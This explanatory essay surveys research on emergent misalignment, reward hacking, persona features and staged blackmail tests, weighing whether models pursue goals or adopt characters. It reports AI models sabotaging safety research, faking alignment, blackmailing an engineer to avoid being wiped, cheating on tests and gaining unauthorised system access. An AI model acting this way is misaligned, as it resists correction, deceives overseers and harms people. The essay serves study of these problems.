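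Mazeika and colleagues expected some of this, so they modelled preferences as probabilities, and they found that larger models answered more consistently across versions of the same comparison. But every version forced a choice, so a model that regards all lives as equal could not give that answer, and any slight bias in how it breaks ties would affect the fitted curve. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, and they take the pattern in its forced choices to be the real value. The direct answer could equally be the considered view, and the pattern could be noise from associations in the training text. To decide between these interpretations, we would need to see whether the pattern or the direct answer better predicts what the model does, for example when it allocates medical supplies.

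Consistency is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A program that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle of preferences, but we wouldn't say it valued long descriptions. That rule couldn't explain the results on gambles, but the models might have produced them by knowing well what people consider desirable and what leads to what. More capable models had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

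The paper's closest test of action is a set of open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that their preferences extend beyond choosing "A" or "B", but the models only had to give an answer. None of these tests required a model to work for an outcome or overcome an obstacle to it.

So there is decent evidence that large models have stable patterns of choice, which is enough for preferences on some philosophers' accounts. There is much less evidence that models pursue what they prefer. The same caution applies to the finding that more capable models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't indicate that present models actively resist such changes. (They also found that more capable models were generally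 more averse to gaining power by coercion, a result that gets less attention.)

### From insecure code to bank robbery

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates as high as half in some models.

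Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. An AI system is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users want, and "emergent" means that broad misconduct appeared after training on a narrow task. Unlike emergent abilities, emergent misalignment isn't defined by model size, though the survey by Berti and colleagues covers both. Other researchers have produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters.

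According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. It didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the insecure code had an educational purpose. The second comparison is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, but the educational purpose changed what the code suggested about its author.

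Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also found it when they trained separate copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight more subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money fast, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than training on absurd ones.

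Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in another model, o3-mini. The model saw no examples of bad answers and received only a score that rewarded wrong ones. A score carries far less information than a worked example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training brought out something already present in the model.

A goal of harming people does not explain these results well, because the advice resembles what a villain in a comedy would say. An agent with that goal would have good reason to hide it, and would do more harm by giving a trusting user a plausible but dangerous investment tip than by telling them to rob a bank.

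### The toxic persona

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of separate features. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. They then narrowed the features down:

1. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and picked out the 1,000 features, of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most.
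2. They added each one artificially to the original model's activity, to see whether it caused misconduct.
3. They kept the ten that did so most strongly, and subtracted them from the misaligned models to see whether the misconduct went away.
4. They looked at which texts activated each of the ten.

The strongest feature responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's safeguards by telling it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Some of the o3-mini models described their new role in their written reasoning, with phrases such as "bad boy persona".

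A calculation shows why a few thousand lines of bad code might bring out a whole character. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant it is imitating is malicious, and 99% that it is careful. A careful programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 90%. After one program with a hole, the probability of malice is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%,

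and after a second it is about 99%. If a teacher had asked for the hole, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this sum, and a careless programmer would explain the holes as well as a malicious one. But Wang and colleagues propose something similar. Strengthening a bad character makes the bad code more probable, which is what training rewards, and the character's other traits come with it.

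If so, the character should already be present before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant pattern of activity in a model before anyone had trained a misaligned version. This makes the pattern a more plausible cause, since one found only afterwards might merely reflect the result of the training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised the rate of misconduct in four open models to as much as 62% by strengthening a single feature. To find the source of such features, they searched a million web documents for text connected with them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

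*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would train a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve the way it plays other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, a change of character would be enough to explain the effect.

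Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misconduct in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This may suggest that the model had no firm goal, since such a goal might be harder to remove, but the evidence isn't conclusive because training can change goals too.

### When cheating spreads

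*Reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, is a more realistic source of misconduct than training on deliberately bad examples. For example, a model scored on passing tests might end the program before the tests run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to the gap between what developers want and the simpler measure they can reward.

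In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in training. Around the time it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere, in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In its reasoning, it also planned to pretend to share its developers' values.

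Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so honest solutions failed, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct in several ways. In one scenario, the model worked for a trading firm that would expand the model's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model had the chance to frame somebody.

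Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models trained on problems that allowed no cheating. But the difference almost disappeared when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The inoculated models cheated just as much, for the same rewards, but the cheating didn't spread to other misconduct. That is hard to explain if rewards for cheating had simply given the model a general goal of winning by any means. It makes more sense if cheating is evidence of a bad character only when it goes against someone's wishes. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same effect, although another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

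Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this permissive view before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated view of a practice is therefore a poor guide to how learning that practice will change the model, which is another reason to be careful with stated preferences.

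Misconduct does not always spread. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored zero on the study's main test of misalignment, though they deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. Cheating can also lead only to more cheating, rather than to other kinds of misconduct. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly amplified cheating a model had picked up earlier, and that the cheating carried over to kinds of task the model hadn't trained on.

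### How far does a trained character carry?

If training can bring out a bad character, it might also bring out a good one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic after Claude 4 models misbehaved in staged dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI system reads in company emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which gives it the opportunity to blackmail him.

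The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. With about 10,000 examples, the average rate of misconduct across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%. But these gains didn't carry over well to a broader set of tests.

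Another training set used very different examples, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Although the assistant never had to act, this training matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on the broader tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

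Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, so when the model acted alone with tools, it followed patterns it had learned from text about how AIs behave and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

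*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months later, is less encouraging about this kind of training, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which also included more failures than the headline result suggests. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it thought and what Claude thought, though the answers should have matched if it had fully taken on the character.

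### Four explanations compared

The explanations make different predictions, although they can overlap. A character may have goals, for example.

| Explanation | In new situations | When incentives change | When something blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pursued goal | Misconduct appears wherever it would serve the outcome | It stops when it no longer helps | The model looks for another route |
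| An adopted character | A cluster of related traits appears, even where there is nothing to gain | Little changes unless the character would care | A schemer persists, while a cynic may only complain |
| A learned habit | Misconduct appears where the cues resemble those in training | It continues for a while after it stops paying | The model repeats the usual steps or gives up |
| Role play prompted by the test | Misconduct appears in scenes that read like a story, and fades in dull ones | It follows the plot and ignores the payoff | The model does whatever suits the story |

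A model trained on bad car advice went on to suggest bank robbery, which fits the idea that it learned a general character much better than the idea that it learned a habit confined to cars. The character a model shows also seems to depend on context. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and it then gave malicious answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave ordinary chat safety training to a model that had learned to cheat, and found that it then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

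The effect of changing the AI's name counts against one version of the goal explanation, because a new name shouldn't matter much if the model itself wanted to survive. The effect fits a character or role-play explanation quite well.

The evidence on role play is mixed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Good or bad behaviour in a test may therefore be partly a response to the test. But suspicion doesn't necessarily make models behave worse. Lynch and colleagues (2025), who designed the blackmail test, reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in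 55% of runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it thought it was in a test. This counts against the idea that models misbehave because they have seen through the test, but less against the idea that they get caught up in a story, since a character in a story would also think the danger was real.

Researchers have paid less attention to how models behave when their incentives change. Inoculation prompting comes close, but it changes what cheating means while keeping the reward the same. A direct test would tell the AI, just before it wrote to Kyle, that the plan to wipe it had been cancelled. If it still sent the threat, survival couldn't have been its reason.

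None of these studies blocked a language model's misconduct and then checked whether the model looked for another way to the same outcome. The case that these models pursue goals is therefore weakest on how they respond to obstacles, which was the strongest evidence that the bee swarm pursued one.

On present evidence, the best explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model has adopted a character. This probably also explains why cheating spreads to other kinds of misconduct, though the cheating itself could be a habit or an attempt to get a high score. The blackmail seems to come from a mixture of role play and gaps in training. The preference studies may show only that models have a consistent way of answering questions.

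### Staged tests and real break-ins

Critics say that staged tests encourage people to see motives in what models do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into what the apes did. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in AI research, which they said also used too few control conditions and tended to describe results in terms of what models want.

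The blackmail test illustrates their point. In one run that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model reasons that its "primary goal" is to serve American interests and that being decommissioned would prevent this. The prompt had given it that goal, and the scenario supplied the threat of decommissioning, the secret and the means of using it. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. Even an honest demonstration can be a poor way to find out how often a behaviour occurs or why.

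The usual reply is that models can do harm whether or not they have intentions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

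These incidents also weaken the claim that only dramatic scripts produce misconduct. They don't show that the models had formed goals of their own, because the people running the tests set the narrow task.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning selects for pursuing outcomes. A set of habits may be enough to earn a high score on short, similar tasks, but not on long and varied ones, where tools break and the first plan fails. There, a model that keeps track of the outcome and looks for other ways to reach it will score higher. Developers want this ability because it makes agents useful.

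The argument is sound, but it doesn't determine which outcome the model will come to pursue. In CoinRun it may have been the end of the level. In other models it could be whatever the user asks for, which would be much less alarming, or a high score by any means. The argument also doesn't explain the blackmail, because misconduct in Kutasov and colleagues' baseline model fell during reinforcement learning, though that training was aimed at harmlessness. They add that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Both views are consistent with the argument from selection, since developers are giving models longer tasks and more reinforcement learning.

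Cutting off a model's internet access prevents break-ins under all four explanations, but developers need to know which one is correct to choose the right retraining. More varied training examples should help if the model acted out of habit, and stories about well-behaved AIs should help if it was playing a character. If it was pursuing a goal, training it not to use one method may only lead it to another, as when an agent stops editing the tests and starts copying the answers. According to Lindsey, investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Its written reasoning may not reveal this, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.
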